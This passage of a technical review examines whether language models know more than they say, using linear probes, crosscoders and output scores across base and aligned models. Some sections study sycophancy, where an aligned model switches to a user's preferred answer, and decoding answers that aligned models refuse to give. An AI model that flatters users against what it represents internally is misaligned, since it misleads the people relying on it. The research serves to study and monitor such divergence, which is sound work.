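### Surviving is not the same as suppressed

A fact counts as suppressed only if the aligned model gets it wrong. Du and colleagues did not select such cases. They report that the models judged the statements accurately, except for Mistral's supervised version on the negated Spanish set, so there was little withheld knowledge to find.

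*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) confirms this with other models and similar statements from the *Geometry of Truth* collection. Every version of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, from base model to finished assistant, judged the city statements almost perfectly. On more varied facts, answers from the base and final versions of OLMo 2 both had an AUC of about 0.90, and Apertus improved from 0.84 to 0.88. (Laubrock reports d′ = √2 · z(AUC), where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution; the AUCs here are conversions.) The answers of OLMo 3 7B got worse, falling from 0.87 to 0.83, but the AUC of a probe refitted on each version also fell, from 0.91 to 0.88. If post-training had merely suppressed the facts, the probe should have stayed as accurate.

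On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", base models showed a wide gap between what probes could read from their hidden states and what they answered. Probes separated true from false perfectly, or as nearly as the test could measure, in all six base models Laubrock studied. But the OLMo 2 base model's answers had an AUC of only 0.71, and the Apertus base model's had an AUC of 0.27, meaning it tended to rank false statements above true ones. After post-training, the AUCs were 0.99 and about 1. Base models, and not only aligned ones, can therefore fail to use an answer that probes can read, and post-training can bring that answer into use. In the same study, however, post-training worsened most models' judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a text.

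These experiments also make the failed patches of Du and colleagues harder to interpret. Laubrock copied the supervised model's layer-16 states for all the tokens after the statement into the base model, which then judged negated statements as accurately as the supervised model did, so its later layers could evidently use what post-training had changed. Du and colleagues replaced the state of a single token, used other models and copied from a true statement into a false one, so the two results can both be right. But a failed patch is not generally a sign that the base model cannot use an aligned model's states.

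### How far the probes carry over

The table of probe accuracies comes from one layer, a little over a third of the way up the network. Laubrock moved frozen probes between base and final models at every layer and found that, at the last token, they lost more accuracy in deeper layers. In the upper third of the network, the average loss on the truth statements and a set of hotel reviews was 0.5 to 1.1 units of d′, with one exception. A fall in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76. Yet probes refitted on the final models at two thirds of the depth still classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly. If a base model's probe fails in the late layers of an aligned model, the aligned model may still encode the answer along a different direction.

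All the statements in the table were also affirmative. In the base models Laubrock tested, a probe fitted on affirmative statements about cities usually ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUC of 0.18 for OLMo 2 and 0.16 for Apertus. The probe seems to have measured whether the city and country belong together, ignoring the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, probes fitted in the same way reached 0.69 and 0.98. Post-training had changed what the "truth direction" for affirmative statements tracked, but a test using only affirmative statements could not have detected this.

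*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false claims also detect sycophancy. Models answered science and mathematics questions, then answered them again with an invented biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. The paper paired each case in which the model switched to the user's answer with one in which the biography and question were the same but the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its own. The probes separated the two kinds of reply with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the aligned versions.

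A probe trained on the sycophantic cases scored above 0.95 in the aligned 70B model, and one trained on all the types of truth together also did well. The aligned model's states therefore still distinguished sycophantic from honest replies, but largely along a direction that probes trained on ordinary factual statements do not find. Du and colleagues found high transfer accuracy for city names and chemical symbols, but that accuracy can't be assumed to hold for answers given under pressure.

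The wording of the prompt affects which truth direction a probe finds, even without any pressure. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes fitted on bare statements with probes fitted after an instruction to judge whether the statement was correct. For simple factual statements, the two directions were almost at right angles. Du and colleagues gave both models the same prompts when they tested truth, but people normally use the assistant with instructions and a chat format.

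It is also unclear which part of post-training causes a given difference. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) points out that publicly released base and aligned models differ in training data, duration and implementation as well as in the training objective. In the study by Du and colleagues, the supervised and Instruct versions of Llama were trained separately from the same base model on different data, so comparing the two doesn't isolate what preference training added.

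### Answers that aligned models decline to give

Refusals offer a more direct test because the aligned model actually withholds an answer. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three aligned models, Gemma 2 in two sizes and Yi-6B-Chat, for numbers about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. The questions included the average IQ of a country's inhabitants, the divorce rate in an occupation and a politician's net worth. The models refused 63% of the time on average, but the rate varied by question and model. The larger Gemma never refused to give a country's population, for instance, so some of the numbers in the study were not withheld.

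The researchers then elicited answers to the questions that the models had refused. Separately, they gave each model a neutral sentence that only named the country, occupation or person, and saved the last token's hidden state. They trained a linear probe, here a regression that outputs a number instead of a class, to predict the elicited answer from that state. The probe therefore had to rely on what the model represents when it only reads the name.

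For countries' average IQ, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the elicited answers exceeded 0.8 in all three models. For occupations, the larger Gemma reached about 0.7 on most questions and more than 0.9 on some, while the two smaller models did worse, often around 0.6. A correlation of 0.7 means the predictions account for about half the variation in the answers. The figures are probably somewhat too high, because Shrivastava and Holtzman chose the best layer for each question using the same held-out data they used to score it.

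They also trained probes on the base models, which answered without any special elicitation, and applied them unchanged to the aligned models. For many questions about countries and occupations, these frozen probes predicted the aligned model's elicited answers about as well as its own probes did. The frozen probes did much worse on questions about political leaders and invented people. The aligned models' own probes often failed on the same questions, so this failure is not good evidence of erasure. For an invented person there is also no fact to retain, so the model has to make up a number when asked.

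The labels in this study were the models' own numbers. Shrivastava and Holtzman don't claim that any of them are correct, and some of the quantities hardly have a correct value. A language model's figure for a country's "average IQ" may reflect only a stereotype in its training text. An association between a name and a number survives post-training here, and calling it "refused knowledge" makes it sound more reliable than it is.

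The probe may not track the quantity in the question. A country's wealth is related to its infant mortality, its corruption score and probably the IQ a model would assign it. If the hidden state for a country's name represents wealth, a probe could predict all three from wealth alone. Ruling this out would require checking whether the probe still predicts the answers among countries of similar wealth.

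Some answers may also have formed only in response to the eliciting prompts. Probes fitted on hidden states from those prompts usually predicted the answers better than probes fitted on hidden states from the neutral sentence, and with one of the two methods the correlation was more than 0.1 higher for nearly all questions. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that the models may be partly confabulating to suit the prompt.

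To find out whether the models use these associations, the researchers had them compare up to 15,000 random pairs for each question, such as which of two countries has more income inequality. A Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into one score s for each country, occupation or person, chosen so that

P(i ranks above j) = σ(s(i) − s(j))

fits the choices as well as possible. In the larger Gemma, the ranking of occupations by these scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the ranking by the probe's predictions, both for IQ and for the percentage of women. Questions with weak probes tended to have weak correlations here too.

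The researchers take this as a sign that aligned models actively use the information they refuse to state. The correlation is compatible with that, but the researchers did not intervene on the hidden states. They also had to elicit the comparison answers, because the models typically refuse those questions too. The result shows that two kinds of elicited answer agree with each other and with the hidden states. The researchers did not test their own example of the danger, which is that a stereotype about someone's occupation could influence the advice the model gives that person in an ordinary conversation.

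### Comparing the models feature by feature

A probe looks for one property chosen in advance, while other methods compare a base model and its aligned version more broadly. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for single neurons tied to particular people, places and things, mostly in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B. For 190 of 200 such entities, including Barack Obama, whose neuron was in layer 2, the most closely tied neuron was the same in the base and aligned models. Suppressing an entity's neuron in the aligned model sharply reduced performance on that entity and had comparatively little effect on another. Activating the correct neuron also helped more than activating a wrong one. This evidence is more specific to factual knowledge than a general truth direction and includes an intervention, but it comes from only one model family.

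A sparse autoencoder represents each hidden state with a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and many of these features correspond to recognisable topics. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained one on the base version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. At five of the six layers tested, this autoencoder worked almost as well when inserted into the aligned version as one trained on that version. It did worse only at the deepest layer, which fits Laubrock's finding that the two models differ most near the output.

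A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models at once:

h(base) ≈ b(base) + Σ f(j) d(j, base)

h(aligned) ≈ b(aligned) + Σ f(j) d(j, aligned)

The sum is over features j, and b is a constant. For a given text, each feature has one strength f(j), shared by both models, and a separate vector d in each model. A feature whose vector is zero in the base model appears to be new in the aligned one.

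Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that features that look exclusive to the aligned model often exist in the base model too. The usual training method penalises long vectors, so a feature that is weaker in the base model can be shrunk to zero there. A combination of other features can also represent the same information in the base model. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the aligned model were artefacts of these two effects. A method that keeps only the strongest features and doesn't penalise length largely avoided the problem.

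The features that remained concerned refusals, questions about the model's own feelings, the limits of its knowledge and similar matters of conduct. About 40% of them were active mainly on the tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. The researchers then built a hybrid that ran the aligned model's later layers on the base model's middle-layer states. They tested two ways of bringing its output closer to the aligned model's. One replaced the base model's states with the aligned model's at the turn-marking tokens only, and the other added the more distinctive half of the candidate features. The first brought the output at least as close as the second.

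This supports, but only indirectly, the view that post-training mostly changes how the model behaves in a conversation and leaves its factual knowledge intact. The support is indirect because facts from pretraining should be among the features that both models share, which Minder and colleagues left largely unexplored. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionaries cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one.

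One feature that Minder and colleagues found is directly relevant to sycophancy because it is active when the user states something false. It may be new or a rotated version of something in the base model, but either way the aligned model has a signal that could count against agreeing with the user. The published examples don't show whether the feature stays active when the model agrees anyway.

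## How much more do the hidden states know than the answers show?

Du and colleagues tested simple statements that aligned models mostly judged correctly. Gekhman and colleagues instead used questions that models usually get wrong, and proposed a measure of knowledge that works the same way for hidden states and outputs.

The measure starts from a score, which is any rule that uses the model to give a number to a question q and a candidate answer. The knowledge K that a score reveals is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that it ranks the right way:

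K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (total number of pairs)

Here a is a correct answer and b is a plausible incorrect one. Different forms of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", count separately. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, although the experiments used only one wording.

K is in effect an AUC computed within a single question. An AUC over a whole dataset can be high just because the score separates easy questions from hard ones, and that separation doesn't help rank two answers to the same question.

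An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. The researchers define a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin. Nobody can test every external score, so they chose three. The first is the probability of producing the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The second corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of those token probabilities. The third, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "correct" when a separate prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and the candidate answer.

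### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores for the six candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-corrected | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
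| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. Correcting for length also puts "Volvo" just behind "BMW Group", which lowers K to 2/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" beats three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", but a tie doesn't count. "Volvo" beats two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

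A perfect K shows only that the probe ordered the answers correctly. The probe gave its top-ranked answer a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" just 0.080, so a cut-off of one half would have rejected all six answers.

### How the study kept the probe from learning the facts

The questions covered four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. They put about 1,700 test questions to each of three aligned models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, the model generated one answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and 1,000 more by random sampling. The reference answer was missing from these for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it.

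Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged whether each answer matched the reference. The researchers checked 1,080 of its decisions by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%. This figure is less informative because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1. A more useful result is that, in every relation, at least 90% of the answers the judge marked as correct were correct. Exact text matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers.

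A probe that learned the facts during its own training would not show what the model knows, so the researchers made sure that the training and test questions shared no subjects or answers. They also trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one that the model produced under more random sampling. If the wrong answers had come mostly from unfamiliar questions, the probe could have learned to detect familiarity instead of correctness.

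As a further check, they trained classifiers on only the words of the question and answer, or on the model's input vectors for those words. On a balanced test, these classifiers scored 49% to 51%, while a probe on the hidden states of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored 64%. The probe therefore uses something the model computes, although 64% is a modest accuracy for judging single answers.

### The size of the gap

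The probe had a higher average K than every external score in all twelve combinations of model and relation. Its average relative gap over the best external score was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment with 200 samples per question, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 12.5%. Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, so scale alone may not close the gap.

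P(True) was the best external score everywhere, and it explains why Llama's gap was so small. Llama was much better at checking a proposed answer than at producing one. The gap therefore depends on how well the researchers prompted the model, and a better checking prompt could shrink it. The output logits may also hold information that none of the three external scores captures.

Later work has found similar gaps with other methods. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that choosing answers from hidden states beat log-probability scoring by up to 32 percentage points on factual benchmarks. But log-probability was among the weaker external scores in the original study, so beating it is not enough to establish hidden knowledge. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes a gap between what probes read from the hidden states and which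 option the model picks.

### Answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which required that no correct answer had appeared in any form, that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and that K was 1.

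Gekhman and colleagues describe these answers as perfectly known, which goes further than their evidence. The researchers supplied the answer, and the probe examined the hidden state only after the model had processed it. This is evidence that the model can recognize the answer, much as a person who can't recall an actor's name may still pick it from a list. It doesn't show that the answer was present in the hidden states when the model had read only the question.

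The reference answer is also the only candidate that the model didn't sample itself. In training, the probe's correct examples all matched a reference answer exactly, while the wrong ones came from very random sampling. The probe might therefore have learned to favour names that look like clean database entries. The word-based classifiers failed, which is evidence against a crude version of this explanation. Inserting a false name from the same database and measuring how often the probe ranks it first would be a more direct control.

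### Why the probe improves answers so little

If the probe can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, a model could sample many answers and return the one the probe scores highest. With 1,000 samples, this raised average accuracy from 21.2% for greedy decoding to 23.7%. Picking the most probable sampled answer gave 22.3%, so the probe added only 1.4 points.

The main obstacle is that no selection method can find an answer that isn't in the pool, so even a perfect selector would have reached only 44.3%. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the pool, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%, but doing this in practice requires already having the answer.

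The probe also missed nearly half of the questions for which a correct sample was available. Some of those samples were probably lucky guesses that the model had no way to recognise. A high K doesn't guarantee a correct first choice either. If the comparisons were independent, one correct answer would come ahead of m incorrect ones with probability

K^m

With a K of 0.9 and 20 wrong answers, the chance that the correct answer ranks first is only 12%. Real comparisons are not independent, as the formula assumes, but it shows how the correct answer can score higher in most pairs while a wrong answer still ranks first.

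The gap in K doesn't predict the gain from selection, because K measures how well every form of the correct answer is ranked, whereas selection needs only one of them in first place. Gemma had the largest gap but improved only from 22.7% to 23.7%, while Llama had the smallest gap of the three and improved from 22.1% to 25.4%. For example, suppose a question has two correct and three incorrect answers, which makes six pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. If the correct answers are ranked first and last, only three pairs are in the right order, but the selected answer is correct. If they are ranked second and third, four pairs are in the right order, but the selected answer is wrong.

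### Where in an answer the signal sits

Several of the same researchers had already found that probes can detect errors in ordinary, longer replies. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested the base and aligned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. Their main finding concerns which token to probe. The correctness of the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" depends only on "Hartford", but earlier studies usually probed the last token of the prompt or of the reply.

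The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the reply went on, and peaked at the exact answer. On trivia questions, a probe on the aligned Mistral model had an AUC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the end of the reply, while the best output-based score reached 0.75. The probe's advantage was much smaller for the aligned Llama model, where it reached 0.83 and the best output-based score reached 0.79. The advantage was largest on Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to. The probes reached 0.92 and 0.93 on that test, and no output-based score exceeded 0.63.

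Orgad and colleagues then applied each probe to the other nine datasets. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5, but little of this transfer remained once they subtracted what the output logits alone could achieve, except between datasets that call for similar skills, such as different collections of factual questions. Their measure was also lenient, since it counted a probe that ranked answers in reverse order as a success. They concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one. Ying and colleagues propose that models have both general and specialised truth directions, so a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of the two.

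Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled replies. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, such as those the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, but it hardly rose where the model was already mostly right. The large gains therefore came from the groups with the most room for improvement, and are compatible with the 2.5-point gain that Gekhman and colleagues found across all questions.

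### What the probe may be detecting instead

Most error-detection results compare answers to different questions, so a probe can do well by recognising hard questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tests this by sampling ten answers per question from reasoning models and comparing only answers to the same question. The probe's AUC was still well above chance but lower than its overall AUC, and how often an answer appeared among the samples predicted its correctness about as well. This result weakens the case for hidden knowledge in those models, because answer frequency can be measured without access to the hidden states.

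Superficial differences can help identify a correct answer even among answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that chose among four sampled answers to each of 39 questions. It picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only superficial features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, did so 35 times. After the author removed answers without a readable result, the probe led by 27 to 24 on 32 questions, but that difference is too small to be conclusive. The K study is less open to this objection because its answers are short names and its word-based classifiers failed.

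In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise the deeper objection that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, and that what it has learned can lead to a wrong answer as easily as to a correct one. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly say that he studied there and wrongly say that he was born there.

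To separate such errors from plain guesses, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the output changed. A large change meant the wrong answer depended on an association with the subject. For Llama 3 8B, detectors had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on wrong answers without this dependence, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on those with it. The easily detected errors were about five times as common, so a detector can do well overall while nearly failing on the others.

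This is a serious problem for the claim that probes read truth, but a lesser one for K, which compares candidate answers to one question. In the Volvo example, a probe even ranked the correct company above one that the model strongly associates with "B58". But one example can't show how often this happens, so repeating the K study separately for the two kinds of error would be informative. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) suggests comparing the probe with one trained on a different model's hidden states. If the second probe predicts the first model's errors just as well, the signal isn't private to the first model.

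### Hidden, or only hard to recall?

A fact that doesn't appear in 1,000 direct answers may still appear under other conditions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including Qwen3-32B, on the same four relations, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning consistently increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer in up to 100 samples. Part of the benefit didn't depend on the content of the reasoning. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on these relations rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Recalling related facts helped further.

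Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reach a similar view using only model outputs. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in its original context. For example, a model might be given the passage about the band Oasis that leads up to the name of the club where they first played. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% without reasoning. The definitions account for part of this gap, because encoding required success on either of two tasks and recall required success on all four questions. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that the models didn't recall directly. They suggest that knowledge that seems accessible only through hidden states may often just need the right context.

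Training can also bring out answers that sampling misses. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three aligned models for correct short answers given without written reasoning, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in training. Accuracy rose by a relative 27% or so. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the trained models correctly answered 6 to 13% of the test questions whose answer hadn't appeared in 128 earlier samples. Some of these may be better guesses, but the result shows that a model can contain an answer that doesn't appear in a finite sample of its outputs. None of these three studies used probes, so it is unknown whether a probe would have ranked the recovered facts first.

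### What this says about alignment

The K study tested only aligned models because those are the ones people use. It therefore can't show whether post-training caused the gap or the base models already had it. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that post-training may concentrate probability on a single answer or reward fluent style over accuracy, but they didn't test either idea. Their questions contain no user opinion and no reason to refuse, so the wrong answers are failures of recall, not sycophancy. *LUMOS* (2026) adds that studies of such gaps rarely check what the training data contained, which makes it hard to tell a forgotten fact from one that was never in the data.

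Orgad and colleagues found internal signals of correctness in base models too, which shows that these signals don't depend on alignment. Probes that identified which trivia questions a model consistently answered correctly had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.86 in the base versions of Mistral and Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 in the aligned versions. This test doesn't measure hidden knowledge, however, because it doesn't compare an internal score with external ones on the same question.

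Outputs do sometimes get worse after post-training. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked base and aligned models for the areas of 100 places, sampling 8 to 12 answers for each wording. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of places with at least one correct answer fell from 95% in the base model to 69% in the aligned model. For Gemma 2 27B, it fell only from 82% to 77%. Khalil and Mourad infer from the larger fall that the aligned model forgot facts. The recoveries after 128 failed samples make that inference unsafe, because a model whose answers have become less varied would also give fewer correct ones in a dozen attempts.

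Reduced variety can't be the whole explanation, though. If alignment had only concentrated probability on the answer that was already most likely, the most frequent answer would have stayed the same. But in Gemma 3 27B, the share of places for which the most frequent answer was correct fell from 88% in the base model to 59% in the aligned model, and giving the aligned model the base model's prompt format didn't help. The ranking of the answers had changed, and without probes on both models we can't tell from these results whether the aligned model's hidden states still favoured the correct ones.

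## How much of that knowledge is already in the output probabilities?

Tests of factual recall must reduce the probabilities of a whole answer to one score, so a better scoring method might always close part of the gap between a probe and the output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, avoided this problem with a task whose answer is a single word, YES or NO. The logit margin between the two words captures the model's whole preference between them, so it is a fair baseline for a probe.

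### A model that always answers YES

In each trial, the model saw numbered premises and a candidate conclusion and had to say whether the conclusion followed. The problems used 30 logical structures, each written in 20 subject areas, which gave 600 valid conclusions. A language model then made an invalid version of each conclusion with a single change, usually making a positive claim negative or the reverse.

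Qwen3-0.6B, an aligned model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 invalid conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules. Listing the options in the opposite order made no difference.

A linear probe did far better on the same trials. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every structure had been tested. At layer 18, the probe had an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave an AUC of only 0.759. When the invalid conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the valid ones, the probe still had an AUC of 0.897.

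Some of this signal comes from the conclusion alone. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, presumably because a reversed claim often sounds implausible. But when an invalid conclusion only swapped the roles of two things, a probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The hidden states therefore contain information about whether the premises support the conclusion, though 0.964 overstates how much logic the model performs.

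The margin between the model's YES and NO logits, without any probe or training, had an AUC of 0.887. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the output logits contained about five-sixths of the signal that the probe found. From the earlier numbers alone, nearly all of that signal would seem to be missing from the output.

### The threshold offset

A margin can rank conclusions well even when the model gives them all the same answer. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 9 and 8, and two invalid ones have margins of 6 and 5. A positive margin means YES, so the model answers YES to all four and is right about two. The AUC is still 1 because both valid conclusions score above both invalid ones. Subtracting 7 from every margin gives the valid conclusions 2 and 1 and the invalid ones −1 and −2, which makes all four answers correct.

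Villuri and colleagues measure this threshold offset by dividing the mean margin by the standard deviation of the margins. In the example, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.6, so the offset is 4.4 standard deviations. For Qwen3-0.6B it was 4.6.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, has names for the two quantities involved. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines the sensitivity d′, which reflects how well the evidence separates the two classes, and the criterion c, which gives the position of the cut-off:

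d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here H and F are the shares of valid and invalid conclusions, respectively, that receive a YES, and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If valid and invalid conclusions are equally common, a judge with H = 84% and F = 16% has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, and is right 84% of the time. Another judge with H = 98% and F = 50% has almost the same d′ but a c of about −1, and is right only 74% of the time. If a model outputs YES for every conclusion, H and F are both 1 and z is infinite, so its sensitivity has to be estimated from the margins rather than from its answers.

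### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues use the AUCs of the margin and the probe to distinguish three cases.

| Case | AUC of the logit margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | moving the threshold |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | access to the hidden states |
| Absent | low | about as low | neither of these |

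In the miscalibrated case, the output step ranks the conclusions well but the cut-off is in the wrong place, as in the example with 9, 8, 6 and 5. In the concealed case, the hidden states separate valid from invalid conclusions along a direction the output step does not use, as in the made-up model whose third number affected neither logit. No threshold on the margin can then recover the answer.

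The word "absent" is slightly too strong for these measurements, because a linear probe can miss an answer that the model can give. Villuri and colleagues also use "undetected", which is safer.

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, with some concealment. Valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart along the direction that the output step uses, compared with 2.28 along the best probe direction. In the 4-billion-parameter model of the same family, the separation was 3.74 along both directions.

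### Repairing the answers with one number

If the threshold is the main fault, moving it should correct most of the wrong answers. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, again holding out each structure in turn. The fitted value was always close to 2.93, so the new rule accepts a conclusion only if YES has at least 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The probe reached 89.8%, so changing the threshold alone closed about three quarters of the gap.

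Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, but it required knowing that half the conclusions were valid. If only one in ten were valid, the median would still accept half of all conclusions.

Corrections of this sort predate the debate about hidden knowledge. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) estimated GPT-3's preference for certain answers by replacing the question with an empty input such as "N/A". *Batch Calibration* (2023) instead averaged the model's scores over a batch of real questions. On the logic task, the method with empty inputs raised accuracy to only 55.9%, and its estimate of the offset changed by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. The offset evidently depends on the prompt's content, so one has to measure it on real questions.

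Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold (81.4% accuracy). Across the same 1,120 trials, adding the examples reduced the margins' offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 but raised the AUC only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore worked mainly by moving the threshold, although they also changed the order of some trials (the rank correlation was 0.79). Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, well above what any threshold on the original margin achieved, so reasoning probably adds computation.

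The threshold also explained much of the models' sensitivity to wording. Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with different phrasings, option orders and pairs of answer words, 90 combinations in all. Accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. This is partly arithmetic, since a large offset puts nearly every margin on one side of zero. More informatively, the AUC of the margin varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, so rewording the question mostly moved the threshold rather than changing the ranking.

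For the same reason, a threshold fitted to one wording doesn't work well for all others. Accuracy was 77 to 83% when the two wordings had similar offsets, but 63 to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found even less transfer in 12 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They subtracted each option's average log-probability, estimated from 500 questions. When they applied this correction to another prompt format or model, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one case in ten.

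### Larger models and base models

The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks in larger models. The table gives Villuri and colleagues' results for three aligned Qwen3 models. "Free answer" is the accuracy of the text the model wrote, and "forced choice" is the accuracy when the model's answer is taken to be YES or NO, whichever had the higher logit.

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
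| Free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model's written answers scored lower than the middle model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Using the logits to force a choice between YES and NO raised the score from 84.8% to 94.3% without a new threshold. The gain therefore came from reading the logits instead of the text, although Villuri and colleagues credit their fitted threshold, which reached 94.2%.

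Both scores are close to the maximum, so an advantage of 0.008 can remove a large share of the remaining ranking errors. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe cut the share of valid–invalid pairs put in the wrong order by nearly half, from about 2.0% with the margin to about 1.1%. The practical gain was still small. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe was right on 52 of the 82 trials that the model answered wrongly, but it was wrong on about 30 that the model had answered correctly.

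Preference training did not create the offset. The base version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model also answered YES almost every time, with an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and a margin AUC of 0.91. The 4-billion-parameter base model had almost no offset and was right 91.4% of the time. It is unclear whether post-training increased the offset in the small model, because the base and aligned versions need different prompt formats. The small aligned model's margin AUC fell to 0.60 with the base model's prompt.

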